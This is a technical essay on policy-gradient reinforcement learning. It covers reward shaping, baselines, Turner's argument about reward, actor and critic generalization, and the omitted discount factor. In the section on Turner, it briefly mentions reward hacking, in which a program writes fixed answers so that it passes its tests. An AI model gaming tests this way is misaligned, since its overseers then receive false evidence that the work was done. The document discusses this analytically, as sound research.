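Shaping still affects learning in practice, because a new critic starts without the right offset. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe balancing a pole on a cart, where the only reward is a penalty for crashing. A potential based on how far the pole leans gives the agent early evidence that tipping is bad. A poor potential can waste exploration and slow learning, but the optimal policy stays the same.

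Bonuses that do not come from a potential can change the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses. If the corridor gave an extra 0.3 for each step right and no penalty for a step left, walking from cell 3 to the coin would return 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.47. Stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever would return 1.58, so the optimal policy would never collect the coin. A potential prevents this because moving away from a good state subtracts the bonus that moving toward it added.

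However, a reward change can preserve the optimal policies without preserving advantages. In any one environment, reward changes other than shaping can also leave the optimal policy unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* characterizes the full set of changes that do so. For example, a penalty of 5 for stepping left in cell 1 would not change the best policy in the corridor, but it would change the advantages, and therefore the updates, of any actor that still tried that step.

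### A constant reward for every step

Adding a constant to the reward of every step can matter to the actor if the agent's actions affect how many steps there are. The proof that a constant doesn't matter covers only the case where it is added to the return of every action in a state.

Suppose the agent receives an extra reward of 0.2 per step until the episode ends. From cell 3, walking to the coin gives a return of 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, while avoiding the coin forever gives 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. Any bonus above about 0.11 makes avoiding the coin the best policy. A large enough penalty per step instead makes any quick ending, such as a fall into a pit, better than a long walk to the coin.

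If episodes never ended, the bonus would add 2 to every return in every state and cancel out. For it to cancel in the corridor, the step that reaches the coin would need a bonus of 2 instead of 0.2, on top of the coin's reward, to make up for the bonuses the agent gives up when the episode ends. A potential of −2 in every cell and 0 after the end gives the same bonuses.

### Equal averages, different outcomes

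A baseline leaves the average update unchanged but affects the update from each sample, and a training run follows one particular sequence of samples. In the table of returns, an agent with no baseline that goes left and gets a return of 9 becomes more likely to go left again, even though right is better. With a baseline of 9.5, the same return makes it more likely to go right.

In 1992, Williams described a choice between two actions in which the reward is always positive. With a baseline of zero, learning behaves like a random walk biased toward the better action, and it can end at the worse one. With a baseline between the two possible rewards, every update moves toward the better action. He also noted that his theorem gives no basis for choosing a baseline, since it applies to all of them.

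The usual reason for subtracting a baseline is to reduce the variance of the updates, meaning how much they scatter around their average. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) looked for effects of baselines that variance could not explain. They mostly used natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales updates by how strongly the parameters affect the policy. For the policies they studied, it divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability, so rare actions get large updates.

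Their simplest construction has two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. If p is the current probability of the better action and b is the baseline, a single parameter that favors the better action moves by

- (1 − b)/p if the agent takes the better action
- b/(1 − p) if the agent takes the worse one

each multiplied by the step size. Weighting the two by p and 1 − p gives an average of 1 whatever b is. But with b = −1, taking the worse action lowers the parameter, which makes the same mistake more likely next time. The probability of the better action can then fall so fast that the agent never tries it again. In 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs converged to the worse action for three step sizes, with larger steps getting stuck more often.

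In this example, the baseline with the lowest variance solves the problem because it makes every update identical. This doesn't work in general. In the second construction, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts out taking the worst action about 88% of the time. The lowest-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and then taking the second-best action makes that action more likely, so the policy can settle on it permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance, but it raises the probability of the best action at every step and provably always leads to the best policy.

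They then compared pairs of baselines equally far above and below the lowest-variance one. Although both baselines in a pair have the same variance, the lower ones made policies commit quickly and sometimes wrongly, while the higher ones kept policies exploring for longer. The pattern also appeared in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the nearby rooms and 1 in the farthest. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. The researchers computed the action values exactly, so critic error in those values could not have caused the difference.

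*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei and colleagues, 2023) explains why the state's value works well as a baseline. Without a baseline, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal action, even if the agent observes each action's true average reward. Repeating one action drives its probability toward 1 exponentially fast, so the agent may never try another. With the value as baseline, the updates shrink as the policy commits to one action, because the value approaches that action's reward. The probabilities of the other actions then fall no faster than about 1/t after t steps. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, the agent keeps trying every action, and Mei and colleagues prove that it converges to the best one.

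The variance of these updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so reduced variance cannot be the explanation. The baseline instead changes how aggressively the policy commits to its early samples. However, the proof makes the strong assumptions that the baseline is the true value, not a learned critic's estimate, and that the step size depends on the true average rewards, which a real agent would not know.

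PPO does not use natural policy gradient, so these results carry over only in part. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better action in their two-action example. But in their experiments with a negative baseline, it could still remain near the worse action, because convergence may be very slow. The mechanism depends only on the sign of the return minus the baseline, which suggests it matters for PPO too. In the corridor, for example, the mistaken step left got a positive advantage estimate with a new critic and a negative one with a trained critic.

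The critic's level therefore has some influence on the actor, even though it has none on the expected update. These experiments examine which actions a policy settles on in situations it has practiced, so they do not test which features it would follow in new ones.

### Turner's argument about reward

In PPO and REINFORCE, reward affects the actor only by scaling the score function of actions the agent has already taken. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward therefore reinforces whatever computation in the network produced those actions. On this view, reward is a tool that shapes the network and should not be read as a measure of how good an outcome is.

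Turner predicts that this training will not produce what he calls a "reward optimizer". Such an agent would reliably choose, for example, getting reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting reward. Because the definition is about choices, an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

In the policy-gradient formula, reward scales the actor's updates, but the actor does not see it unless the designers include it in the observations. The formula also supports Turner's point that reward is not a measure of goodness, since returns of 10 and 9 have the same average effect as returns of 1 and 0. In actor-critic methods, though, actions are reinforced according to their advantage, not the reward alone. With a baseline of 9.5, a return of 9 makes the action that earned it less likely.

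The phrase "whatever computation produced the action" also goes slightly beyond the formula. The update changes each parameter according to how much it could raise or lower the action's probability, whether or not that parameter was responsible for the choice. Suppose a policy steps right with a probability that increases with

w₁·(wall signal) + w₂·(coin signal)

where both weights start at 0. In training, the wall and the coin are always to the right. If the network happens to represent the wall signal as 3 and the coin signal as 1, every update changes w₁ three times as much as w₂. After training, the weights are 3c and c for some positive number c. If the coin then moves to the left and its signal becomes −1, the total is 9c − c = 8c, and the agent still tends to go right. If both signals had strength 1, the total would be 0 and the agent would have no preference. The reward is the same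 in both cases, so the difference comes from how the network represents its inputs.

The same reasoning shows why Turner's prediction does not follow from the formula alone. If the network also had a signal for "this step will bring reward", the updates would strengthen that signal's weight. The formula does not determine whether networks develop such a signal or whether it comes to dominate their choices.

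Some of the disagreement with Turner comes from different senses of "objective". The expected policy-gradient update points toward higher average return, so the learning algorithm can be said to optimize reward, but Turner's claim is about the trained policy. Even clear cases of reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, do not settle whether the trained policy aims at reward. A program that writes fixed answers to pass its tests has exploited the reward function, but this does not show that it values reward above everything else.

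Another reply concerns the scope of Turner's argument. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* attributes to gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, the view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply is strongest for agents that plan, because an agent that searches possible futures for the one with the most predicted reward uses reward predictions directly when it acts. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which do not plan in this way. The reply therefore does not undermine his account of PPO's update, but it limits what that account implies about systems that combine learning with planning.

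A third reply is that researchers add selection beyond the gradient itself, because they keep the methods and settings that earn high reward and drop the rest. In the comment thread *reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, one participant considered whether this selection could produce policies that care about reward and concluded that the pressure was probably too weak. That is an informal judgment, and the policy gradient formula cannot settle it because the formula describes updates within a single training run.

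## Ranking actions and predicting returns constrain a network differently

Because the actor needs only the differences between actions, a common argument concludes that training leaves it freer than the critic to settle on something other than the reward. Its steps are:

1. An actor is optimal if it picks a best action in every state it meets. Nothing else about its output affects the return.
2. A critic is accurate only if it outputs the right number in every state.
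3. Picking a best action takes less information about the state than stating its value.
4. So an actor can fit the training data perfectly with simpler and more varied functions than a critic can, and it has more room to succeed for the wrong reason.

In the corridor, an actor can ignore its input and still act perfectly by always moving right. A critic needs its input to be accurate, because the correct values range from 0.729 to 1. The best constant prediction, 0.86, has a root-mean-square error of about 0.10.

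The first two steps are close to definitions. Step 4 is about what each network has to compute. The critic must tell the four training cells apart, but the actor need not, because right is the only best action in each cell. The step is not about how many outputs fit. On those cells, a perfect actor's choices are as fixed as a perfect critic's predicted returns, and outside them the training data constrain neither network.

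Step 3 is true of the corridor but not of every task. Suppose the coin can lie in either end cell, 1 or 5, and the agent starts in cell 3. Under the best policy, the value of the start is 0.9 wherever the coin is, but the best action is left if the coin is in cell 1 and right if it is in cell 5. The critic needs only the distance to the coin here, while the actor needs only the direction. How much less information the actor needs than the critic therefore depends on the task. In CoinRun, as in the original corridor, the direction to the coin never changes.

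### How much error a ranking tolerates

The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. The estimated best action is correct as long as each estimate is off by less than half the gap. In cell 4 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 1 and stepping left 0.81, so the gap is 0.19. If both estimates are off by less than 0.095, stepping right still has the higher estimate, and more accurate estimates would not improve the choice. Any remaining error still gives the critic a positive loss, so training keeps correcting it.

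Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. When the gap is large, a rough estimate is enough to choose correctly. When the gap is tiny, a wrong choice costs little. The formal result assumes that small gaps are rare: among the states that the optimal policy visits, the probability of a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants. The return that an agent gives up by always taking the action with the highest estimate is then bounded as follows:

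loss ≤ constant × (largest error in the estimates)^(1+ζ)

Halving the error halves the bound when ζ = 0, which amounts to no assumption about gaps, and cuts it to a quarter when ζ = 1. In a simulated chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the estimation error after k rounds of updates shrank in proportion to 0.95^k, and the loss in proportion to roughly 0.95^(1.85k), so over 20 rounds the error fell to about 36% of its starting level and the loss to about 15%. The theorem covers only two actions and agents that act directly on estimated action values, which a PPO actor does not do, but it still makes precise one sense in which ranking is easier than regression.

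The argument often comes with the claim that values vary more between states than between actions. Farahmand does not address this, but a simple example shows why it should hold in long tasks. In a corridor with 1,000 cells before the coin and γ = 0.999, the value under "always right" rises from 0.37 in the first cell to 1 in the last. The action gap never exceeds 0.002, because one step in the wrong direction delays the coin by only two steps. The difference in value between the ends of the corridor is more than 300 times the largest gap. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, describe such a task, in which an agent has to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometer away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, a successful episode usually takes 50,000 steps or more, and a single step contributes little to success. They did not measure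 how values vary between states in this task, so it only illustrates the claim.

Gaps are small partly because the value of a bad action assumes that the agent takes it once and then acts well. In cell 1 of the short corridor, a step left lowers the return by only 0.073, although a policy that always stepped left would lose the whole 0.729. Bellemare and colleagues changed the definition of action values so that the agent repeats an action that leaves it where it was. Stepping left in cell 1 is then worth 0, and the gap there grows from 0.073 to 0.729. They proved that this change preserves the value of the best action and never makes a bad action look best. On the bicycle task, policies from the ordinary definition at first circled the goal endlessly, while policies from the modified one reached it much sooner.

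Very different sets of action values can therefore give the same best actions and the same state values. This supports the premise that a ranking of actions only weakly constrains their values.

Small gaps also mean that a critic can have a low loss and still be of little help to the actor. In the 1,000-cell corridor, an error of 0.01 in the critic's output is tiny compared with the range of values, but it is five times the largest action gap. An error that was the same in every cell would almost cancel in the TD errors, but errors that varied irregularly from cell to cell would obscure the difference between a good step and a bad one. Consistent with this, the critics in the simulated trading game separated good states from bad ones but not the effects of two similar actions.

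### More constrained, but not to the reward

The argument so far concerns how much each training rule constrains its network. The extra constraint on the critic does not push it toward the reward, so people cannot use this argument to support the claim that critics track the reward.

Suppose every episode in the short corridor starts in cell 1 and the policy always moves right. Three critics then predict the return perfectly in training. Two are the critics from earlier, which use the distance to the coin and the distance to the wall. The third uses the number of steps since the episode began, assuming something on the screen reveals it. The table gives their outputs when the policy stays the same but something else changes.

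| Change | True V of "always right" | Distance to coin | Distance to wall | Steps elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts in cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Corridor is two cells longer, coin stays in cell 5, agent has walked to cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Coin is in cell 1, agent starts in cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The critic that counts steps contains no information about the coin, and its training loss is zero. The critic that uses the distance to the coin does best when the policy can still reach the coin and worst when the coin is behind the agent.

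Training a critic to predict exact returns rules out some functions that would suit the actor. The critic cannot ignore its input or rely on a feature that stays the same throughout the episode. But a stricter loss can eliminate a feature only if predictions based on it fail to match the observed returns somewhere in the training data. If the coin is always beside the wall, even exact return prediction cannot distinguish the distance to the coin from the distance to the wall.

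The actor's freedom also doesn't determine whether it learns the intended goal. Its policy could head for the coin, head for the wall, or simply move right. Which one training finds depends on what the network learns most easily, as the example of the wall and coin signals showed. If networks favor simple solutions, the actor's freedom lets it use simpler proxies than any accurate critic could, which is the best reason to expect the actor to be the less reliable of the two. Whether networks do favor simple solutions is still a guess, which only a test on trained agents can settle.

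### Why the critic may generalize worse

There is also reason to expect the opposite. If predicting returns takes more information than choosing actions, some of that information may be specific to the training levels. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this difference the policy-value representation asymmetry. They studied Procgen, a set of 16 video games, including CoinRun, with randomly generated levels, so that researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

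Their main example comes from another of the games, Ninja, in which the agent receives 10 for reaching a goal that always lies to its right. Two levels open with nearly the same scene, one on a black background and one on a blue one. The best action in both is to move right, but a PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, so the opening screens have different values. The screen shows only part of the level, so nothing relevant in the opening scene indicates the level's length. A critic can still get both values right by associating the black background with a higher return. This works in training but fails on any new level where the background goes with a different length.

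The difference in length alone changes the value only slightly. The two values are about 9.76 and 9.51 with their γ of 0.999 and an agent certain to finish. Differences in success rate are probably a stronger reason for the critic to recognize levels. PPO's average score on the Ninja training levels was 7.3 out of 10, so it failed in about a quarter of its episodes. A critic that recognized the levels where the agent usually fails could reduce its loss much more than one that only distinguished levels by length.

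Raileanu and Fergus support their account with two observations about PPO agents whose actor and critic share a network. First, they followed the critic's output through one Ninja level. In an agent trained on 200 levels, the prediction rose almost linearly with each step, as if it depended on the number of steps left, but in an agent trained on 10,000 levels it did not. Second, among agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels, those trained on more levels scored higher on new levels but had a larger value loss. This correlation is weak evidence that fitting values harms the policy, because adding levels makes memorization harder for the critic and also gives the actor more varied practice.

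Their experiments with new algorithms are better evidence because they changed the training rule and kept the levels fixed. Decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC) gives the actor and critic separate networks and trains the actor's network to predict advantages as an additional task, on the reasoning that an advantage should depend less than a value on the length of the level. An extension, IDAAC, also penalizes the actor's features if they reveal which of two frames came first in an episode. The table below shows scores averaged over the 16 games, with PPO set to 100. It includes phasic policy gradient (PPG), which also uses separate networks but periodically trains the actor's network to predict values (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020, *Phasic Policy Gradient*).

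| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The paper claims that DAAC and IDAAC beat every other method on both training and unfamiliar levels, but in its results PPG did best on the training levels. This fits the paper's thesis, because PPG trains the actor's features on values, while DAAC and IDAAC, which did best on unfamiliar levels, use advantages instead.

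Replacing DAAC's advantage predictions with value predictions lowered scores on new levels, as did keeping a single shared network and adding advantage predictions to it. This suggests that value gradients in the actor's network hurt generalization, and that a better critic alone does not account for DAAC's success. But the results vary by game. DAAC scored below plain PPO on new levels of CaveFlyer, and well below it on the training levels of Maze. Raileanu and Fergus also say they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

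"Generalization" in these experiments means success on new levels from the same generator. In CoinRun, DAAC averaged 9.2 out of 10 on new levels and PPO averaged 8.6, but the coin was still at the right-hand end. A policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the wall could both score well, so the results do not show which objective either agent had learned.

There is more direct evidence of memorization in the critic. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what they call stiffness, which is the similarity between the changes to the critic's weights that two different states call for. High stiffness means that learning about one state also improves the prediction for others. Low stiffness suggests that the critic is learning states one by one. They trained PPG agents on increasing numbers of levels,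 up to 200, with the total amount of experience fixed, and found that stiffness fell as the number of levels grew. They conclude that a critic trained on many levels tends to memorize the states it has seen. (High similarity can cause trouble too, as with the flat critics in the language-model experiments described earlier.)

They then restrained the critic by lowering its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 and by penalizing large outputs. Averaged over the Procgen games, both changes improved returns on training levels and on new ones. However, the critic's predictions leveled off too early and remained inaccurate later in training. Stiffness is an indirect measure, since it describes how the weights would change and does not test predictions on unseen states. But the improvement from restraining the critic suggests that the critic's memorization was harming the policy.

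A result from Cobbe and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. When they trained the actor and critic separately, the actor almost always needed only one pass over each batch of data, while additional value training kept helping up to about six passes. By this measure, the critic tolerates more repetition than the actor before overfitting. But they measured how quickly agents improved on the distribution of levels they trained on, so a critic could tolerate many passes and still predict poorly on unfamiliar levels.

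### What separate networks encode

In the assembly-line example below, the actor and critic each need some information that the other doesn't. The example comes from Garcin and colleagues, who argue that a single set of features will generally not be ideal for both networks. Features are the numbers that a network computes from the screen and passes to its output module. Garcin and colleagues call features optimal for a network if they allow its lowest possible loss using as few distinct feature states as possible.

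An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The levels differ in the number, type and order of the parts. The actor's optimal features have only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's optimal features have one state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left. If a correct decision earns 1 and γ is 0.9, the value under the best policy is 2.71 with three parts left, 1.9 with two and 1 with one.

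The actor needs features that show whether the current part is defective, the critic needs features that show how many parts are left, and neither can be inferred from the other. An actor with only the count of remaining parts would do best to reject everything, since this at least keeps the episode going. The critic can predict returns perfectly by counting parts and ignoring defects, because the policy it evaluates never makes a mistake. Its predictions are therefore accurate even though they are not sensitive to what earns the reward.

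To see whether real networks specialize in this way, Garcin and colleagues trained three algorithms in Procgen: PPO, PPG and a delayed-critic algorithm from Moon and colleagues. They trained each with shared features and with separate networks, using 200 levels and 25 million steps. They also ran experiments on simulated robots with distracting videos in the background. At the end of training they recorded the agents' behavior on the training levels and estimated the mutual information between the features and several other quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are independent. They chose four measures:

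- information about which training level the agent is in, which a network could use to memorize levels
- information about the return that follows
- information about the action, meaning how well the features of two consecutive frames identify the action taken between them
- information about succession, meaning how easily the features distinguish consecutive frames from unrelated ones

For PPO in Procgen, separating the networks changed the measures as follows, relative to the shared features:

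| Information about | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Level identity | −20% | +35% |
| Return | +37% | +41% |
| Action | +23% | −48% |
| Succession | −96% | +324% |

Most of this matches the assembly line example. The actor's ideal features reveal the action but contain no information about the next part, because parts arrive at random. The critic's ideal features track the time left until the next part, so consecutive frames are easy to recognize. The increase in information about level identity in the critic's features fits Raileanu and Fergus's account, since values reflect everything still to come in a particular level.

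Level identity matters because of a theorem. The difference between the average return on the training levels and on the full range of levels is at most

√(2D²·I / N)

where N is the number of training levels, I is the information about level identity in the actor's features, and D is at least twice the largest possible value. Features that reveal nothing about the level therefore guarantee no difference on average. The bound is loose. With 200 levels, I can reach about 5.3, and with values of up to 10 the bound is then about 4.6. It also applies only to new levels from the same source. It does not limit what happens when someone moves the coin away from the wall, so an actor can satisfy the theorem perfectly and still pursue a proxy.

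Under the theory, information about values need not harm the actor. Some of it is specific to a level, such as the length of a particular Ninja level, and some holds across levels, such as that being close to the goal is good. PPG trains the actor's features on values and still generalizes well. Garcin and colleagues found that this training helped when each update used a large and varied batch, and they suggest that variety favors learning information that holds across levels. They conclude that whether information holds across levels matters more for the actor than whether it concerns values, dynamics or something else.

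The shared PPO network trained for three passes over each batch of data, while the separate actor trained for one and the separate critic for nine. Part of the critic's additional level information could therefore come from the additional passes rather than from the separation.

The drop in the actor's level information also depends on the algorithm. Garcin and colleagues calculated the share of the observations' level information that the actor's features retained. With separate networks, this share fell from 65% to 52% for PPO, but rose from 70% to 75% for PPG and hardly changed for the delayed-critic algorithm. PPG and the delayed-critic algorithm train the actor's features on values even when the networks are separate, which may explain the difference.

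Studies also disagree about whether separation helps performance. Garcin and colleagues found that separate PPO networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. They cite Cobbe and colleagues for the finding that full separation improves learning. But Cobbe and colleagues describe sharing features between the actor and critic as essential in Procgen, and they designed PPG to keep the sharing while avoiding interference between the two losses. Raileanu and Fergus interpret the same results as showing that plain separation makes training drastically worse, so they also trained the actor to predict advantages. The studies used different training settings, such as 100 million steps for PPG and 25 million in the later work, and none of them establishes which difference matters.

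The main limitation of these measures is that they describe the information in a network's features, not its goals. If each critic's features consisted only of the distance it tracks, all four measures would be the same for the coin-distance and wall-distance critics, even though the two give different values as soon as the coin moves. A network's output module can also ignore information in the features, so features that encode the coin's position do not show that the value or the action depends on it. The measurements are good evidence that actor and critic become different functions, which makes it more plausible that they would respond differently to a change, but they do not show which proxies either has learned.

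### How the critic affects what the actor sees

The table shows that the actor's features contained 37% more information about the return after separation, although they weren't trained to predict it. Garcin and colleagues noticed a similar effect when they gave the critic's network an additional task. As they expected, the task changed the critic's features, but it often also changed the actor's features in the same direction, though less. Because the networks were separate, the critic could affect the actor only through the advantage estimates.

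They considered two explanations. The critic might steer the policy toward situations that contain more of the information the critic uses, so both networks receive more of it. Or training on the advantage estimates might help the actor's network extract that information more efficiently from the same kind of observations.

To tell these apart, they measured how much information the observations contained before any network processed them. With separate networks, PPO's observations contained more information about the return. Training the critic on additional tasks also affected the information in the observations. One such task, MICo, arranges the critic's features so that states with different values lie far apart. In most cases, it increased the information about returns and succession. Training the critic to predict the environment's dynamics increased the information about actions.

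The actor, meanwhile, did not become better at extracting information about returns. It retained 89% of this information with a shared network and 90% with separate ones, and giving the critic the MICo task did not change the share significantly. This evidence favors the first explanation for PPO, that the critic changes which data the policy collects.

The second explanation may still be partly right. When the critic was given the MICo task, the share of level information that the actor retained rose from 52% to 60%. The choice of data alone cannot easily explain this rise, because the policy does not choose which level it plays and the amount of level information in the observations hardly varied. However, the researchers based their conclusion on information about returns, which did not show the same rise.

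The critic's influence was usually harmful. Tasks that improved the critic's predictions could lower the agent's score because they biased the data that the policy collected. The effects of combining tasks were hard to predict. Training the actor to predict advantages had little effect on performance, and the MICo task for the critic lowered it, but using both improved performance sharply and reduced the information about returns in the observations.

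Garcin and colleagues attribute the effect to the critic's role as a baseline, but do not work out the mechanism. A baseline does not change the actor's average update, so the influence must come either from how the baseline changes individual updates or from the critic's estimates for later states. In either case, the critic influences which states both networks train on.

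## Which states each network learns from

In PPO, the actor and critic train on the same recorded steps. PPO draws its batches uniformly from this record, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, so each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it. The two networks still learn mostly from different states, because their update rules multiply the visits by different quantities. Averaged over the data, the parameters move in these directions:

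critic: Σ d(s)·(target(s) − V(s))·∇V(s)

actor: Σ d(s)·Σ π(a|s)·A(s, a)·∇log π(a|s)

The critic's sum runs over states, and the actor's runs over states and actions. The weight d(s) is the share of recorded steps spent in state s, target(s) is the average target there, and ∇V(s) is the direction that raises the critic's output for that state. The critic's update is large in states where its predictions are wrong, while the actor's is large in states where the policy still gives substantial probability to actions of unequal value. If the actor stores a separate preference for each action in each state, the expected change in a preference is d(s)·π(a|s)·A(s, a).

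### Ninety corridor cells and ten junctions

Suppose an agent plays ten levels equally often. Each level is a corridor of nine cells that ends at a junction. In the corridor, both buttons move the agent one cell forward. At the junction, one button opens the left door and the other opens the right. One door has a reward of 1 behind it, the other has nothing, and an arrow on the floor points to the reward. Opening a door ends the episode, and there is no discounting. Each of the 100 states makes up 1% of the data. A new agent presses each button half the time, so the true value of every state is 0.5.

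| | 90 corridor cells | 10 junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 90% | 10% |
| Error of a critic that outputs 0 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the critic's total error | 90% | 10% |
| Advantages of the two actions | 0 and 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Expected change in the actor's two preferences, per state | 0 and 0 | +0.0025 and −0.0025 |

Nine tenths of the critic's correction comes from cells where the agent's choice makes no difference. The actor's expected update there is zero.

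Individual actor updates in the corridor can be nonzero. If the agent uses full returns and a baseline of 0.5, every button press there gets an advantage estimate of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which door the agent opens later. These updates cancel on average, so the corridor adds only noise to the actor's training.

Real tasks show a similar imbalance. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained language models using policy gradients from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time, and their entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many candidates. The paper concludes that these high-entropy tokens account for most of the gains in reasoning. The training algorithm had no critic, so the result applies only to the actor. High entropy is also an imperfect sign that a choice matters, since a model may be undecided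 between two words that work equally well.

The dueling network, a Q-learning network with separate streams for values and advantages, gives some evidence about what each stream learns from. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the Atari game Seaquest the average action gap was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. In the driving game Enduro, steering matters only when there is an obstacle ahead. *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021) reports that the value stream responded to the road in general and the advantage stream responded when a crash was imminent. This shows that values and advantages depend on different parts of the screen, but both streams were trained on a single loss, so it doesn't show that PPO's two update rules produce the same split.

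### Features that matter only at the junction

The actor needs the arrow to choose a door, but the critic does not, because the value of a junction is the same whichever way the arrow points.

A feature at the junction can also matter only to the critic. Suppose the actor has learned to follow the arrow, but in half of the episodes both doors are empty. A red lamp, visible only at the junction, is on in those episodes. The correct values are 0.5 in the corridor, 0 at the junction with the lamp on, and 1 with it off. The critic needs the lamp to predict these values, but the actor doesn't need it to choose a door, because both doors are empty when the lamp is on.

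The critic needs the lamp, but using it reduces the loss only slightly. A critic that outputs 0.5 everywhere has an average squared error of 0.25, because every return is 0 or 1. A critic that uses the lamp has no error at the junction, but its squared error is still 0.25 in the corridor, where the outcome is unpredictable. Its average is 0.225, so using the lamp cuts the loss by 10%. If the critic trained on one corridor cell and the junction from each episode, using the lamp would cut the loss by half, from 0.25 to 0.125. The reward, the policy and the correct values are the same in both cases.

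The two networks can therefore learn from different coincidences in the training levels. If the rewarded door happens to be blue in all ten levels, the actor can learn to choose blue doors, and nothing in the corridor will correct it. If levels with green wallpaper happen to give higher returns, the critic can learn to predict returns from the wallpaper, even though the wallpaper does not affect which door is better. The critic has nine chances to learn this in the corridor for every one at the junction.

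The separation is weaker when the networks share features, because the critic's loss in the corridor then changes features that the actor uses at the junction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting values but poor for improving the policy. It also warns that if the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training.

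The weights d(s) matter because networks reuse parameters across states. A critic with a separate output for every state would reach the correct values under any weighting that includes every state, and the weights would only change how fast it got there. When a critic has fewer parameters than states, making one state's estimate more accurate makes others less accurate, as Kang explains in lecture slides on reinforcement learning. The designer therefore has to decide which states matter most. The weights can also affect a network large enough to fit every state when data are limited, as in the lamp example.

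### The missing discount factor

PPO's update gives every time step the same weight because it leaves out the factor γᵗ from the policy gradient theorem, though it still discounts the rewards inside the advantage estimates. At γ = 0.99, the exact gradient would give step 100 about 0.37 times the weight of the first step, and step 500 about 0.007 times.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reports that all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library, omit the factor, and that only one of the eight papers that introduced them mentions this. It also proves that the update without the factor is not, in general, the exact gradient of any objective.

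Their counterexample has two decisions. In the first state, the agent either continues to the second state or ends the episode. In the second state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the episode ends. A separate parameter controls each decision. Let p be the probability of continuing and q the probability of choosing the action with reward 1, and let p′ and q′ be their derivatives, each with respect to its own parameter.

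| Direction of update | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted return, γpq | γ·q·p′ | γ·p·q′ |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return, pq | q·p′ | p·q′ |
| Update without γᵗ | γ·q·p′ | p·q′ |

The last row combines the first entry of the discounted gradient with the second entry of the undiscounted one. No other function has this gradient either. If one did, its total increase between two points would not depend on the route. Suppose p and q both rise from near 0 to near 1. Raising p first gains almost nothing, because q is near 0, and then raising q gains about 1. Raising q first also gains almost nothing, but then raising p gains only about γ. The totals differ unless γ is 1. Nota and Thomas prove the same point with derivatives. The first entry changes with the second parameter at the rate γ·p′·q′, while the second changes with the first parameter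 at the rate p′·q′, and for a gradient these rates would have to be equal.

The update is harmless here because it raises both p and q. In the second example, it leads to the worst possible policy. The discount factor is 0, so the advantages count only immediate rewards, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. At the first step, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. At the second step, action 1 gives −2 but leads to a later reward of 100, and action 2 gives 2 but leads to a later reward of −100. Always choosing action 1 gives a total reward of 99, and always choosing action 2 gives −99.

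With γ = 0, the exact gradient ignores the second step and favors action 1. Without the γ^t factor, the second step counts as much as the first. The first step contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second −4p(1 − p), so the policy moves toward always choosing action 2. That policy has the lowest possible return, with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that long tasks can produce similar examples with γ at 0.99 or higher.

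The proof covers the average update over whole episodes, with exact action values. Within one PPO cycle, the data and advantage estimates are fixed, and the actor's updates follow the gradient of a single function. But that function changes from cycle to cycle, and there need not be one objective that all the updates improve.

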